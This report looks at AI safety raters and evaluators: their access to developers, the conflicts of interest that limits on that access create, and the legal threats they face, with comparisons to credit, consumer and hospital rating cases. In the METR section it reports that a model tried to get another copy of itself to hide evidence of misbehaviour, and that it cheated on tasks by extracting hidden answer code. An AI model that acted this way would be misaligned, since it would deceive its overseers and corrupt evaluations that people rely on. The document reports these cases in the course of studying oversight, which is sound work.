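xAI answered the survey for the December 2025 edition but was not among the five companies that did so in 2026. Its overall score fell sharply, and reviewers reported "no evidence of a meaningful safety team". That could mean that xAI has no such team, or that nobody at xAI told FLI about it.

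The direct penalty for not answering the survey is small. The survey is one of ten indicators in one of six domains, so if reviewers weighted the ten equally, an A for answering would add 4.0 ÷ 60, or about 0.07, to the overall score. That is too little to explain a fall of 0.52. But xAI finished only 0.05 short of a D-, so answering might have raised its grade from an F.

Credit rating agencies have had worse disputes over companies that did not cooperate. In 2004 The Washington Post reported the case of Hannover Re, a German company that insures other insurers. Moody's offered to rate it in 1998, and Hannover declined because it was already paying two other agencies. Moody's rated it anyway, without a fee, and lowered the rating over the following years while Hannover kept refusing to pay. In March 2003 Moody's cut Hannover's debt to junk, and the company lost about $175 million in market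 value within hours. Hannover's managers suspected Moody's was punishing the company for not paying, but Moody's denied using its ratings that way.

An outsider could not tell who was right. Moody's may have wanted the fee, or it may have been cautious because it had less information than the agencies Hannover paid. Hannover did not default, but most companies with junk ratings don't default in any given year, so the outcome does little to show who was right.

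AI raters sell nothing to the companies they grade, which removes the main reason to suspect them. They still have to decide how to grade what a company keeps private. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety research group Redwood Research, says that if a rater makes its best guess, a company that is doing surprisingly badly benefits from hiding it. If the rater assumes the worst, he says, companies have a reason to disclose more, but they can also tell their staff that the rater has no idea what is going on. AI Lab Watch at first gave Google a poor mark for security because Google disclosed little about it, and some people at Google DeepMind found the site less credible as a result.

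### What inside assessors can see and say

METR (2026) was unusually open about the terms of its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave it the finished model, a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual safeguards), the model's raw chain of thought (the text it writes while reasoning) and answers to a questionnaire about risk. OpenAI also told METR about incidents inside the company, including some in which the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. A rater working only from public documents could not have learned as much before release.

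In return METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report. METR says it had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential information, and that the review did not change any of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that rested on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

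Lucas Sato of METR gave more detail about an earlier report, on GPT-5. Sato said METR had removed some wording about an assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some background on an interim report, and that none of these cuts affected its conclusions. That is probably true, but only METR and OpenAI can check. Outsiders might notice if a company blocked a whole report, but they would be much less likely to notice one missing conclusion.

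Even with access, METR still relied partly on information from OpenAI. It tried to estimate the length, in hours, of the software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, more than 270 if it counted as success, and 71 if METR excluded those attempts. METR trusted none of these figures. It concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art partly from the long-term trend and partly from benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

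METR (2026) sorts sensitive information into six levels, and at the most restricted end only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with. This protects the developer's secrets, but it also prevents most of METR's own staff from questioning the work.

AI developers usually decide when an assessor comes in and how much it sees. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are leading developers, says developers engage assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". It wants assessors to have what they need for the job, but no more information than necessary. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for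 "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term.

Government testers can also depend on developers for access. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (April 2026) reported that Britain's AISI could not properly test the final safeguards on GPT-5.5. OpenAI said its own outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked every verified serious jailbreak for cyberattacks, but the public had to take the company's word for it.

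Access can also prevent an assessor from comparing companies, which is the purpose of a rating. Shlegeris argues that companies become less willing to share private information if the assessor will use it to rank them, and describes METR's Frontier Risk Report on four developers as deliberately very hard to use for comparison. The organisations that know most about the companies therefore tend not to grade them, so ratings come mostly from organisations without inside access.

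### Assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

- AAL-1 is the best of current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can speak mainly about one system.
- AAL-2 is their near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the whole company.
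- AAL-3 and AAL-4 would leave the auditor taking progressively less for granted. At AAL-4 an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Neither level is feasible yet.

By this description, METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol is probably close to AAL-1. An auditor at a higher level depends less on the company's honesty but more on its cooperation, because the audit requires staff interviews, governance records and details of training. Brundage and colleagues propose limiting the dependence on cooperation through compulsory disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. Under their proposals, companies could correct factual errors but not influence conclusions.

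Disclosing terms is the easiest of these to start with. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside assessors, has a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for access, independence and transparency in such work. A standard like this makes it harder to leave a company's veto out of the report, though it does not remove the veto.

The table sets out what each kind of access costs.

| Access | What the rater sees | Independence it gives up |
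|---|---|---|
| Public documents (SaferAI) | What the company publishes | Almost none; the company cannot stop or edit the grade |
| Survey answers (FLI) | Some unpublished practices, as the company describes them | Little; the company can decline to answer |
| Released models (Gray Swan, FAR.AI) | How the product behaves | Little, though the company can close a tester's account |
| Unreleased models under a non-disclosure agreement (METR) | Raw reasoning, internal incidents | A lot; the company sets the timing and scope and can block confidential findings |
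| A permanent place inside the company (proposed by Apollo Research) | Roughly what an employee sees | Potentially the most, unless a contract or law stops the company from ending the arrangement |

The cost rises most sharply between the third and fourth rows, where the non-disclosure agreement comes in.

### Testing without permission

Evaluators do not need a developer's permission to test a model that anyone can download, so a developer that releases a model openly cannot choose who tests it. In *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, METR lists 15 evaluation reports, 12 of them partnerships with OpenAI, Anthropic or both. The three done without company involvement all cover openly released Chinese models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team.

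A tester who tries to break a closed model's safeguards may violate the company's terms of use and risk being sued or losing the account. At a workshop in October 2024, according to Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, many speakers called for a legal and technical safe harbour to protect good-faith testers from both. Researchers who find flaws in ordinary software have established ways to report them. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, said there was no equivalent for AI, and that it was unclear whom to tell about a flaw that affects every product built on a model.

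Criminals could also claim a safe harbour by calling themselves researchers, so Brundage and colleagues would protect only testers who follow established good practice, and would keep everyone liable for real harm. Somebody would have to decide who qualifies, and a well-known institute would probably find it easier to prove that it does than a lone researcher would. A safe harbour would help raters such as FAR.AI and Gray Swan, which test what companies sell, but it would not give anyone access to models that a company uses only internally.

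## Lawsuits by companies that were rated badly

There is no well-known case of an AI developer suing over a safety rating. This is weak evidence that developers have not pressured raters, because a threatening letter that persuaded a rater to soften a grade would probably never become public. In the United States, manufacturers, borrowers, software companies, a lawyer and several hospitals have sued their raters. Most of these plaintiffs lost, but some cases took years, and a hospital rater lost at trial in 2026.

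### What the company has to prove

A company that sues a rater for defamation in an American court has to show that the rater published a statement of fact about it, that the statement harmed its reputation, and that the rater was at fault. On matters of public concern, the company generally also has to prove that the statement was false. Small errors don't make a statement false if its substance is accurate.

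Product disparagement, also called trade libel or injurious falsehood, covers false statements about what a company sells. It is harder to prove than defamation because the company usually has to identify a specific financial loss, such as a cancelled order, and show that the rater knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility that it was.

Raters usually reply that a grade is an opinion. The Supreme Court set the limits of that defence in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990). A newspaper columnist had written that a school wrestling coach lied under oath about a brawl, and the newspaper argued that the First Amendment protected the column as opinion. The Court disagreed, reasoning that adding "in my opinion" to "Jones is a liar" doesn't help the writer, because readers will assume the writer knows facts that support the charge. On matters of public concern, the First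 Amendment protects statements that nobody could prove false and statements that no reasonable reader would take as fact. A rater therefore gains little by labelling a claim "opinion" if evidence could settle whether the claim is true.

The other main defence is that the rater acted without actual malice. The National Constitution Center explains that under *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) a public official must prove actual malice, meaning that the publisher knew a statement was false or showed reckless disregard for whether it was true. The Supreme Court later extended the rule to public figures, and left it in place in mid-2026. OpenAI or Google would almost certainly count as a public figure, but a smaller developer that stays out of public debate might not.

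Few plaintiffs can meet this standard. Trump Media and Technology Group, President Trump's social media company, sued The Washington Post for $3.8 billion in 2023. About three years later, in July 2026, a federal judge threw the case out because the company had no evidence from which a jury could find actual malice (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). According to the judge's reasons, which Volokh quotes in *Trump Media Group Loses Lawsuit Against Washington Post*, the company had to show "well beyond a preponderance of the evidence" that the Post knew its statements were false or seriously doubted them, but the reporter had investigated thoroughly and interviewed a named source with first-hand knowledge.

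### Suits over test results

Consumers Union, the nonprofit that publishes *Consumer Reports*, takes no advertising and buys the products it tests. These policies protect it from the pressures that corrupted credit ratings, but manufacturers have still sued it.

In 1970 Consumer Reports reviewed a Bose loudspeaker and wrote that the sound of individual instruments "tended to wander about the room". Bose sued its publisher, Consumers Union, for disparagement. The trial judge found that the sound had only moved along the wall between the two speakers, and that the engineer who wrote the description must have known it was wrong. In 1984 the Supreme Court ruled for Consumers Union, holding that the engineer's inaccurate description of what he had heard did not prove a deliberate falsehood. It also held that appeal judges must independently review the evidence of actual malice, which gives a rater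 that loses at trial a second chance.

Suzuki got further by challenging how Consumers Union ran its test. In 1988 its magazine rated the Suzuki Samurai, a small off-road vehicle, "Not Acceptable" because it tipped up in sharp turns. Suzuki sued in 1996, after the magazine had repeated the story. The Samurai had completed the usual course without tipping up, and a senior editor had said that if nobody else could roll it, he would. The testers then changed the course, and the vehicle tipped up. In 2002 two of three appeal judges held that a jury could conclude from this that Consumers Union had rigged the test. The two sides settled in 2004 without any payment. Consumers Union kept its rating but conceded that readers might have misunderstood its claim that the Samurai "easily" rolled over.

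Isuzu sued over a similar rating of its Trooper. In 2000 a jury found that several of the magazine's statements were false and that it had made one of them with reckless disregard for the truth, but awarded Isuzu no damages.

FAR.AI and Gray Swan test AI models directly and publish factual claims that a court could check against their records, such as that an attack worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests. If FAR.AI had kept adapting its attacks until one company's model failed, while testing the others only once, that company's lawyers would surely cite the Suzuki Samurai case, in which Suzuki accused Consumer Reports of changing its rollover test until the car tipped. Running the same prompts against every model under identical conditions is good science and would also be FAR.AI's best defence.

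### Suits over grades

Courts have been much quicker to reject suits over grades. In 1993 the Jefferson County School District in Colorado hired S&P and Fitch, but not Moody's, to rate its bonds. While the district was selling them, Moody's published an unsolicited notice that gave the district a negative outlook because of "ongoing financial pressures". Buyers withdrew their orders, and the district said that the higher interest it then had to offer cost it $769,000. It suspected that Moody's was punishing it for choosing other agencies, as Hannover Re's managers would suspect a decade later. In 1999 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the suit because the phrases were too vague to be proved false. The district's other claims failed despite the suspected motive because they depended on the same protected words. But the court did not declare every rating immune, and a specific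 false statement in one could still be grounds for a suit.

Compuware, a software company, was paying Moody's for its rating when Moody's downgraded it in 2002. Compuware sued for defamation and breach of contract, arguing that Moody's had made factual errors and had not done the competent work it was paid for. In 2007 another appeals court found no evidence of actual malice and described a credit rating as a prediction that rests on an analyst's discretion. It applied the actual malice test to the contract claim too, because Compuware's alleged losses came from the publication of the rating. Otherwise any company that pays for its own rating could avoid the test by suing over a bad grade under the contract.

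Gartner, a research firm, ranks technology suppliers on a chart called the Magic Quadrant. ZL Technologies, which sold software for archiving email, sued in 2009 because Gartner kept placing it among the "niche" players. ZL objected that Gartner gave too much weight to sales and marketing while advertising its own research as objective. The courts ruled that nobody could prove a position on the chart false, even though it was based partly on objective data.

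John Henry Browne, a Seattle defence lawyer, sued Avvo in 2007, days after the website launched, over the mediocre score it gave him. Avvo scored lawyers out of ten. Browne relied on Washington State's consumer protection law, but the judge still treated the score as opinion, because a reasonable reader would understand that it depended on which facts Avvo counted and how it weighted them.

| Case | What the rater published | Result | Time in court |
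|---|---|---|---|
| Bose v. Consumers Union | Description of a loudspeaker's sound | Rater won in the Supreme Court | About 13 years |
| Suzuki v. Consumers Union | Result of a rollover test | Settlement without payment | 8 years |
| Isuzu v. Consumers Union | Result of a rollover test | Jury found false statements but awarded nothing | About 3 years |
| Jefferson County School District v. Moody's | Negative outlook | Dismissal | About 4 years |
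| Compuware v. Moody's | Downgrade | Rater won without a trial | More than 4 years |
| ZL Technologies v. Gartner | Position on a chart | Dismissal | 2 years |
| Browne v. Avvo | Score out of ten | Dismissal | 6 months |

None of the four suits over grades reached a trial. A judge can often decide that a statement is an opinion by reading it, while a dispute about what testers did usually requires documents and witnesses. This gives raters an awkward incentive to publish ratings that are hard for readers to check, because those are also harder to attack in court. FLI keeps its weights private, which makes its grades hard to interpret and nearly impossible to prove false.

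### "F for existential safety" and "has no safety team"

Suppose a rater writes that a developer gets an "F for existential safety" and "has no safety team".

No evidence could prove the F false, because the grade depends on how much planning a reviewer thinks the danger requires, and experts disagree about that. The developer might argue, following *Milkovich*, that an F implies undisclosed damaging facts. But FLI publishes the evidence its reviewers read, so this argument would be weak. A factual error in that evidence would give the developer a stronger case.

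The claim that a developer "has no safety team" is a statement of fact that a staff list could disprove, and it would harm the developer's reputation. If it were false, the rater would have to argue that it had acted without actual malice. A rater that had searched public sources and asked the company but received no answer would probably be safe, but one that published the claim despite having a letter from the company's head of safety in its files would be at serious risk of losing the case.

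The Future of Life Institute reported "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI, which is considerably safer legally than saying that xAI has no safety team. The claim is about the evidence, and "meaningful" is a matter of judgement, so xAI could not disprove it just by naming a few safety employees. But many readers will take it to mean that there is no team, and a court would consider what a reasonable reader understood. In the same sentence, the institute also reported no evidence of "any ongoing engagement with existential-safety concerns", which is riskier because a single recent paper or internal project might contradict it.

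FLI could have written that xAI did not answer its survey and that FLI found no public description of a safety team by 3 June 2026. FLI could prove all of this from its own records. This wording is also fairer to xAI, because it gives readers the other possible explanation for the missing evidence. Asking xAI to comment on the sentence before publication would let xAI correct any mistake and give FLI a record of having taken care.

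### X and the Center for Countering Digital Hate

A company that can't prove defamation may sue on other grounds. In 2023 X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that had argued in its reports that X was allowing hate speech and misinformation to spread. This is the closest case to a suit by an AI developer, because xAI took over X in 2025.

X's claims included breach of contract and violation of a federal law against computer misuse, according to the digital rights group EFF. X did not sue for defamation. CCDH had collected posts automatically, which X's terms of service prohibit. X wanted compensation for the advertisers it lost after the reports came out.

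In *X Corp v. Center for Countering Digital Hate, Inc., et al* (Breyer, 2024), a federal judge in San Francisco dismissed X's suit after about eight months. Techdirt quotes the judge as saying that X wanted "to be spared the burdens of pleading a defamation claim" while still complaining about harm to its reputation. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which supported CCDH, had argued that companies should not be able to use contract claims to punish criticism. X appealed, and the ACLU and other civil liberties groups asked the appeals court to uphold the dismissal in their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2024). The court does not seem to have ruled yet.

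The decision protects raters mainly against claims for losses caused by their criticism. X might have done better if it had asked only for the cost of the extra load on its servers. An AI developer that disliked a jailbreak test could likewise sue for what the testing cost it, but that would usually be too little to justify a suit.

### The hospitals that did not answer the survey

The Leapfrog Group, a nonprofit founded in 2000, gives American hospitals safety grades from A to F twice a year. It uses data that hospitals report to the federal government, plus its own voluntary survey. Until 2024, a hospital that didn't answer the survey usually got the average score of similar hospitals on some of the missing measures. Leapfrog reasonably worried that this rewarded hospitals for not answering. From autumn 2024 it gave most of these hospitals the lowest score that any participating hospital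 had received on each of four measures: computerised drug orders, bar codes on medicines, intensive care staffing and hand hygiene.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2026) set out the effect in its ruling. Hospitals that did not answer got 60 points out of 400 on the four measures, while the average participant got 362. No participant had received the lowest score on all four. The four measures also made up 31 per cent of a non-participant's grade and only 24 per cent of a participant's, because Leapfrog left out some other survey items and spread their weight over the rest. Leapfrog's formula is not a simple average, but if it were, the low scores would cost a hospital about

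31 × (362 − 60) ÷ 400 = 23 points out of 100

compared with an average participant. Palm Beach Gardens Medical Center went from a C to an F when the method changed.

Palm Beach Gardens and four other Florida hospitals, all owned by the for-profit chain Tenet Healthcare, sued in April 2025. They had stopped answering the survey during the pandemic. In 2021, the last year they took part, they scored 370 out of 400 on the same measures. They first sought damages but then dropped that claim and asked only for a court order, so a judge, not a jury, tried the case. Todd (2026), in *Litigators of the Week*, quotes one of their lawyers as saying that they mainly wanted to stop the conduct.

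The hospitals relied on Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, under which a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to the consumer's detriment. Judge Donald Middlebrooks ruled for the hospitals on 6 March 2026, after a five-day trial.

The main problem was that the grades looked like measurements of safety but partly reflected hospitals' refusal to complete Leapfrog's survey. Leapfrog told readers on its website that a grade reflected a hospital's safety, "not whether they complete the Leapfrog Survey". It also called the method peer-reviewed, which the court found to be untrue, and the expert panel had never voted on the change. Leapfrog disclosed that it assigned scores, but a marketing professor testified that it took 23 clicks to reach the relevant footnote. The full explanation was on page 16 of a document that only about 3 per cent of visitors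 to the hospitals' pages opened.

Leapfrog's own emails damaged its case. Its chief executive, Leah Binder, had described the lowest score as "a major incentive to report", and a member of its expert panel called the method a "backdoor approach to penalizing nonparticipation". Leapfrog also had a financial interest in participation, because insurers and other organisations paid between $7,500 and $252,607 for its data in 2022. An internal document recommended increasing participation to support those prices. After the change, participation rose from 73 to 79 per cent. Middlebrooks concluded that Leapfrog had designed the penalty to coerce hospitals.

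The grades affected patients. One man with an open finger fracture left West Boca Medical Center against medical advice after his daughter looked up the hospital's grade.

Middlebrooks thought the evidence was inconclusive on whether the hospitals deserved their grades, although he saw several signs that the assigned scores had made the grades worse. Leapfrog's expert removed the four assigned scores and found that the grades stayed equally poor. The hospitals' expert gave the hospitals average scores on seven missing measures and reached a different conclusion. Middlebrooks held that even a technically true grade could break the law if it misled consumers. In a defamation case, the hospitals would have had to prove that the grades were false, and they might well have lost because the evidence was inconclusive.

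*Statement from Leapfrog President and CEO Leah Binder* complained that the trial had focused on one nuance that probably didn't change the grades and had ignored evidence that the hospitals were harming patients. The complaint is fair if the aim is to protect patients, but it doesn't justify telling patients that taking part in the survey made no difference.

The legal criticism is more persuasive. *Leapfrog Group's legal defeat underscores challenges of rating hospital quality* (Bannow, 2026) quotes law professor Barak Richman, who argues that the Florida law exists to protect customers and that Middlebrooks used it to protect the party being rated. One answer is that hospitals are also Leapfrog's customers, though they pay only after receiving their grades. Bannow reports that most of Leapfrog's revenue comes from hospitals that pay to use its logo and other materials to promote their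 scores, and Middlebrooks cited such payments when he counted hospitals as consumers.

### The appeal and the cost so far

Leapfrog asked Middlebrooks to reconsider, arguing that its grades were protected opinion, that the order required a finding of actual malice, and that it was an unconstitutional prior restraint (a ban on speech before publication). He rejected all three arguments on 17 June, according to *Leapfrog's bid to undo safety grade ruling rejected, $10.5M fee fight deferred* (Twenter, 2026).

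The Leapfrog Group (2026) announced that it filed its opening brief with the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit on 10 September. Law360's *Media Backs Hospital Ratings Co. in 1st Amendment Dispute* reported that large news organisations had sided with Leapfrog because they feared the effect on the press. The court's timetable in *Good Samaritan Medical Center, Inc., et al v. Leapfrog Group* (2026) runs until 18 December, so a decision is unlikely before 2027. Richman expects the appeals court to overturn the ruling, which seems quite possible because the older cases gave grades much more protection than Middlebrooks did.

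In May 2026 Leapfrog gave no grade to about 450 hospitals that had not taken part in its survey, according to WUSF's *Federal judge denies Leapfrog Group's appeal of decision on hospital safety grades* (2026). Some of those hospitals may have been dangerous, and the ruling has left their patients with less information than they had under the old method.

The five hospitals also want Leapfrog to pay their $10.5 million in legal fees. Middlebrooks postponed that decision until the appeals are over. The sum is at least 45 per cent of what FLI spent in 2025, excluding grants to other charities. A rater as small as SaferAI would be unlikely to survive a bill that large.

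In November 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, also sued Leapfrog over low scores for hospitals that declined its survey. The main allegation is that Leapfrog had no data to support those scores (Gay, 2026, *Florida sues hospital rating group over allegedly misleading safety grades*). The suit names both Binder and the organisation as defendants (LaPointe, 2026, *Florida AG sues Leapfrog over ‘bogus’ hospital grades*). People who run small raters may find being sued personally more frightening than a suit against their employer.

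### Raters that score their own surveys

The order against Leapfrog protects only five hospitals, but other states have similar consumer protection laws. One of the hospitals' lawyers told Todd that nonprofit status and "watchdog branding" do not shield an organisation whose conduct is unfair or deceptive. Any rater that marks companies down for ignoring its questions should take the case seriously, even if Leapfrog wins its appeal.

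The court order forbids Leapfrog to lower the five hospitals' grades for failing to supply data. If the same rule applied to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), it could not use its survey indicator.

FLI would otherwise have a much better defence than Leapfrog. It lists the indicator openly and gives it very little weight, doesn't invent scores for missing answers, and sells neither data nor logos to the companies it grades. A company would also find it harder to show that a bad grade is likely to harm consumers, because someone who chooses a different chatbot risks far less than a patient with an open fracture who leaves a hospital.

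The weak point is that FLI counts the survey toward an overall letter grade that it presents as a grade for safety. A reader who sees only xAI's F would not know that answering the survey might have raised it. FLI could leave the survey out of the grade and report beside it whether the company answered. Companies would then have less reason to answer, but the lost marks evidently didn't worry the four that ignored the survey.

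Missing evidence is harder to deal with than a missing questionnaire. Leapfrog had a rule against grading any hospital that lacked more than six measures, and an AI rater could adopt a similar rule and publish "not enough information". But that would reward companies for hiding poor practices, which Shlegeris also sees as a problem when raters make a best guess. Middlebrooks thought that even a score of zero would wrongly suggest that a hospital had performed poorly when it hadn't taken part.

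SaferAI and Stanford's transparency index are less exposed to lawsuits because they tell readers that they are grading documents and disclosure. When SaferAI gives a framework a zero for a principle it never mentions, the score accurately describes the framework. AI Lab Watch came closer to Leapfrog's method early on, when it marked Google down on security for disclosing little, although its author sold nothing and was open about the uncertainty.

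### Getting a suit dismissed early

Even a hopeless suit can ruin a small rater if it lasts long enough. Lawyers call a suit meant to silence a critic a SLAPP (strategic lawsuit against public participation), and most American states have anti-SLAPP laws. In California, the defendant first shows that the suit arises from speech on a public issue. The company must then show that it has a realistic chance of winning, or the judge dismisses the case. The costly exchange of documents and testimony normally stops while the judge decides, and a defendant who wins can recover its legal fees. CCDH used this law against X. South Dakota was one of the last states without an anti-SLAPP law until July 2026, according to Benesch's *Defamation Dispatch* (2026).

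Anti-SLAPP protection depends heavily on where the company sues. X sued another critic, Media Matters, over a report showing advertisements next to pro-Nazi posts. It filed the suit in a federal court in Texas, where the regional appeals court had ruled that the state's anti-SLAPP law does not apply in federal cases. In 2024 the judge refused to dismiss the suit. By then Media Matters had laid off staff, and it blamed the layoffs on the legal attacks against it.

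California's anti-SLAPP law has also become a little weaker. According to Mondaq, since October 2025 a defendant who loses an anti-SLAPP motion in a federal court there can no longer appeal immediately, and so may face years of litigation first. Defendants who win may still have to pay their own legal fees. The Media Law Resource Center's *MediaLawLetter* (2026) describes a defamation claim against the comedian John Oliver that a court dismissed, partly because his statements were opinion, while refusing him fees under New York's anti-SLAPP law. Anti-SLAPP laws also protect mainly against suits by private parties, and California's expressly does not apply to enforcement actions by public prosecutors.

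The European Union adopted an anti-SLAPP directive in 2024 and gave member states until May 2026 to put it into national law. It covers civil cases with a cross-border element, which would include almost any suit by an American developer against SaferAI in France. A court can dismiss a manifestly unfounded claim early, order the company to put up money for legal costs, and penalise it for an abusive suit. Member states must also refuse to enforce a judgement from outside the EU if the suit behind it was manifestly unfounded or abusive. "Manifestly unfounded" is a demanding standard. A suit over a grade of F would probably meet it, but a suit over a factual claim, such as that a company "has no safety team", might not.

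English law protects raters less. It has no actual malice rule, and a defendant who argues that a statement is true has to prove it. The loser also usually pays most of the winner's costs. The Defamation Act 2013 offers some protection. A company must show that the statement caused or is likely to cause it serious financial loss, which would be hard for a developer with fast-growing sales. A rater can defend a grade as honest opinion if it indicates the basis for the opinion and an honest person could have held it on the facts. For a mistaken factual claim, its best defence would be to show that it reasonably believed publication was in the public interest, and having asked the company for comment would help a great deal. England's anti-SLAPP provisions, passed in 2023, cover only cases connected with economic crime.

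An English court will not hear a libel case against an American rater unless England is clearly the most appropriate place for it. If a developer won there anyway, the SPEECH Act, a 2010 American law, would stop American courts from enforcing the judgement unless the case met First Amendment standards. FLI's money in the United States would therefore be fairly safe, but a rater with staff and a bank account in London would not have this protection.

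## Subpoenas, lost insurance and government pressure

A company can force a rater to pay for lawyers without suing it. In an American lawsuit, either side's lawyers can issue subpoenas demanding documents from people outside the case, without asking a judge first. Anyone who receives one has to search their files or find a lawyer to explain why they won't. Anti-SLAPP laws are little help, because they let a judge dismiss a claim, and a subpoena isn't a claim against its recipient.

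In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised its plan to become a for-profit company. One was FLI, which had given OpenAI a C that July. The demands that became public cover legislation, OpenAI's restructuring and its critics' funding, but not the grade.

### From Musk's lawsuit to the nonprofits

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and invested $38 million in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He sued in 2024, alleging that OpenAI had broken its commitment to remain a nonprofit, and in February 2025 he offered $97.4 billion to buy it. Many nonprofits also opposed OpenAI's restructuring. Encode, whose president later sat on the FLI panel that graded OpenAI, filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments.

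OpenAI began by serving separate subpoenas on Encode and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, in early August 2025 (Krietzberg, 2025, *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*). A sheriff's deputy delivered Calvin's to his home during dinner. FLI's Max Tegmark received one the same month. On 19 August a man arrived with legal papers at the home of Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of the Midas Project. FLI got its own subpoena on 2 October. The other four organisations subpoenaed were the San Francisco Foundation, Ekō, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (Field, 2025, *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came*).

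OpenAI published its nine requests to Encode, and the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #15*, reproduces them. A few were narrow, such as the request for documents about any gift or loan from Musk. Others went much further:

- the name of everyone who had ever funded Encode, with the amount and date of each contribution;
- every document about OpenAI's governance or any possible change to it;
- every document about SB 53 or its potential effect on OpenAI.

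Calvin received the subpoena while the California legislature was still debating SB 53, and Encode was one of the bill's main supporters. Two of the requests also covered Encode's dealings with FLI, which they listed alongside Musk, Meta and Mark Zuckerberg. OpenAI had some reason to ask about FLI, since Musk had funded one of FLI's early grant programmes. OpenAI also requested Encode's correspondence about SB 53, which has a less obvious connection to Musk's lawsuit.

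Johnston's subpoenas did not mention SB 53, but he says they in effect demanded a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public the Midas Project had spoken to about the restructuring. Some of those conversations were confidential. The Midas Project had helped publish *The OpenAI Files*, a 50-page report that used former employees as sources, and full compliance would have identified them to OpenAI.

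Any rater that relies on people inside companies could face the same demand. FLI promises to keep its reviewers' individual grades confidential, but a broad enough subpoena could cover those too.

### OpenAI's explanation and the denials

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know whether Musk or other competitors were behind its critics. He pointed out that Encode had not fully disclosed its funding and had supported Musk early in the case. He called subpoenas routine and said requests for "all" documents were standard language, which lawyers on both sides would then negotiate down. Ann O'Leary, an OpenAI lawyer, said the company wanted to learn whether the groups' backers held stakes in competing companies, according to The Decoder. OpenAI also maintains a web page that accuses Musk of a smear campaign and of coordinating with Zuckerberg.

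Calvin replied that Musk did not fund Encode and that nobody there had ever spoken to him. Johnston said that if OpenAI had just asked whether Musk funded the Midas Project, he would have answered "man I wish". The San Francisco Foundation said it had told OpenAI months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk. FLI's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, called the subpoenas "quite broad".

Kwon also argued that the Midas Project had appeared suddenly around the time of Musk's suit. Landymore's *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands* reports Johnston's reply that it was 19 months old. It was therefore founded around March 2024, within weeks of Musk's first suit against OpenAI, so Kwon was roughly right about the timing. But timing is poor evidence of funding, and the Midas Project had written that Musk ran xAI so badly that it made OpenAI look "saintly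 in comparison".

O'Leary's question about who funds the critics was fair, and readers of safety ratings should ask it too, since several donors to AI safety organisations have invested in Anthropic. The requests to Encode were a poor way to answer it, because they covered much more than funding and the answers would have gone to OpenAI instead of the public. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the nonprofits' legal costs. Some of OpenAI's own staff were uneasy. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" in a post covered in The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*.

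### What became of the subpoenas

OpenAI seems to have got very little from the subpoenas. Under the federal rules, someone outside a case can object to a subpoena in writing, and the party that sent it must then ask a judge to enforce it. Encode objected to handing over private communications, and Calvin says OpenAI never replied. Kwon says Encode's lawyer denied having some of the material and refused to provide the rest, and that the period for collecting evidence then closed. Johnston's lawyers told him he did not have to produce everything, and as of October he had not.

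On 29 August 2025 a federal magistrate judge blocked OpenAI from demanding more evidence about Musk's offer and Meta's part in it, according to *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025). The judge had allowed such demands earlier but reconsidered after seeing how much OpenAI was "attempting to drive through this opening". The order did not rule on the nonprofits' objections, but the subpoena to Encode asked about the same subjects, the offer and Meta. FLI received its subpoena five weeks after the order.

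OpenAI completed its restructuring that October. Musk's case went to trial in the spring of 2026, and on 18 May a jury took two hours to find that he had sued too late. The judge accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, but Fortune (2026) reports that the judge thought there was substantial evidence for the jury's finding. Because the case was decided on when Musk sued, the nonprofits' files about their donors could not have affected the outcome.

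The episode shows that a small organisation can often resist an excessive subpoena if it quickly finds a lawyer who knows the rules. Johnston said the tactic might have worked on him if he had been "a bit more green". A rater that did not know it could object might have handed over its sources.

### The Midas Project's insurance

Johnston tried to buy legal insurance after receiving the subpoenas, but every insurer he approached turned him down. He told Field that at least one said explicitly that it was worried about the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. "It kind of made us uninsurable," he said.

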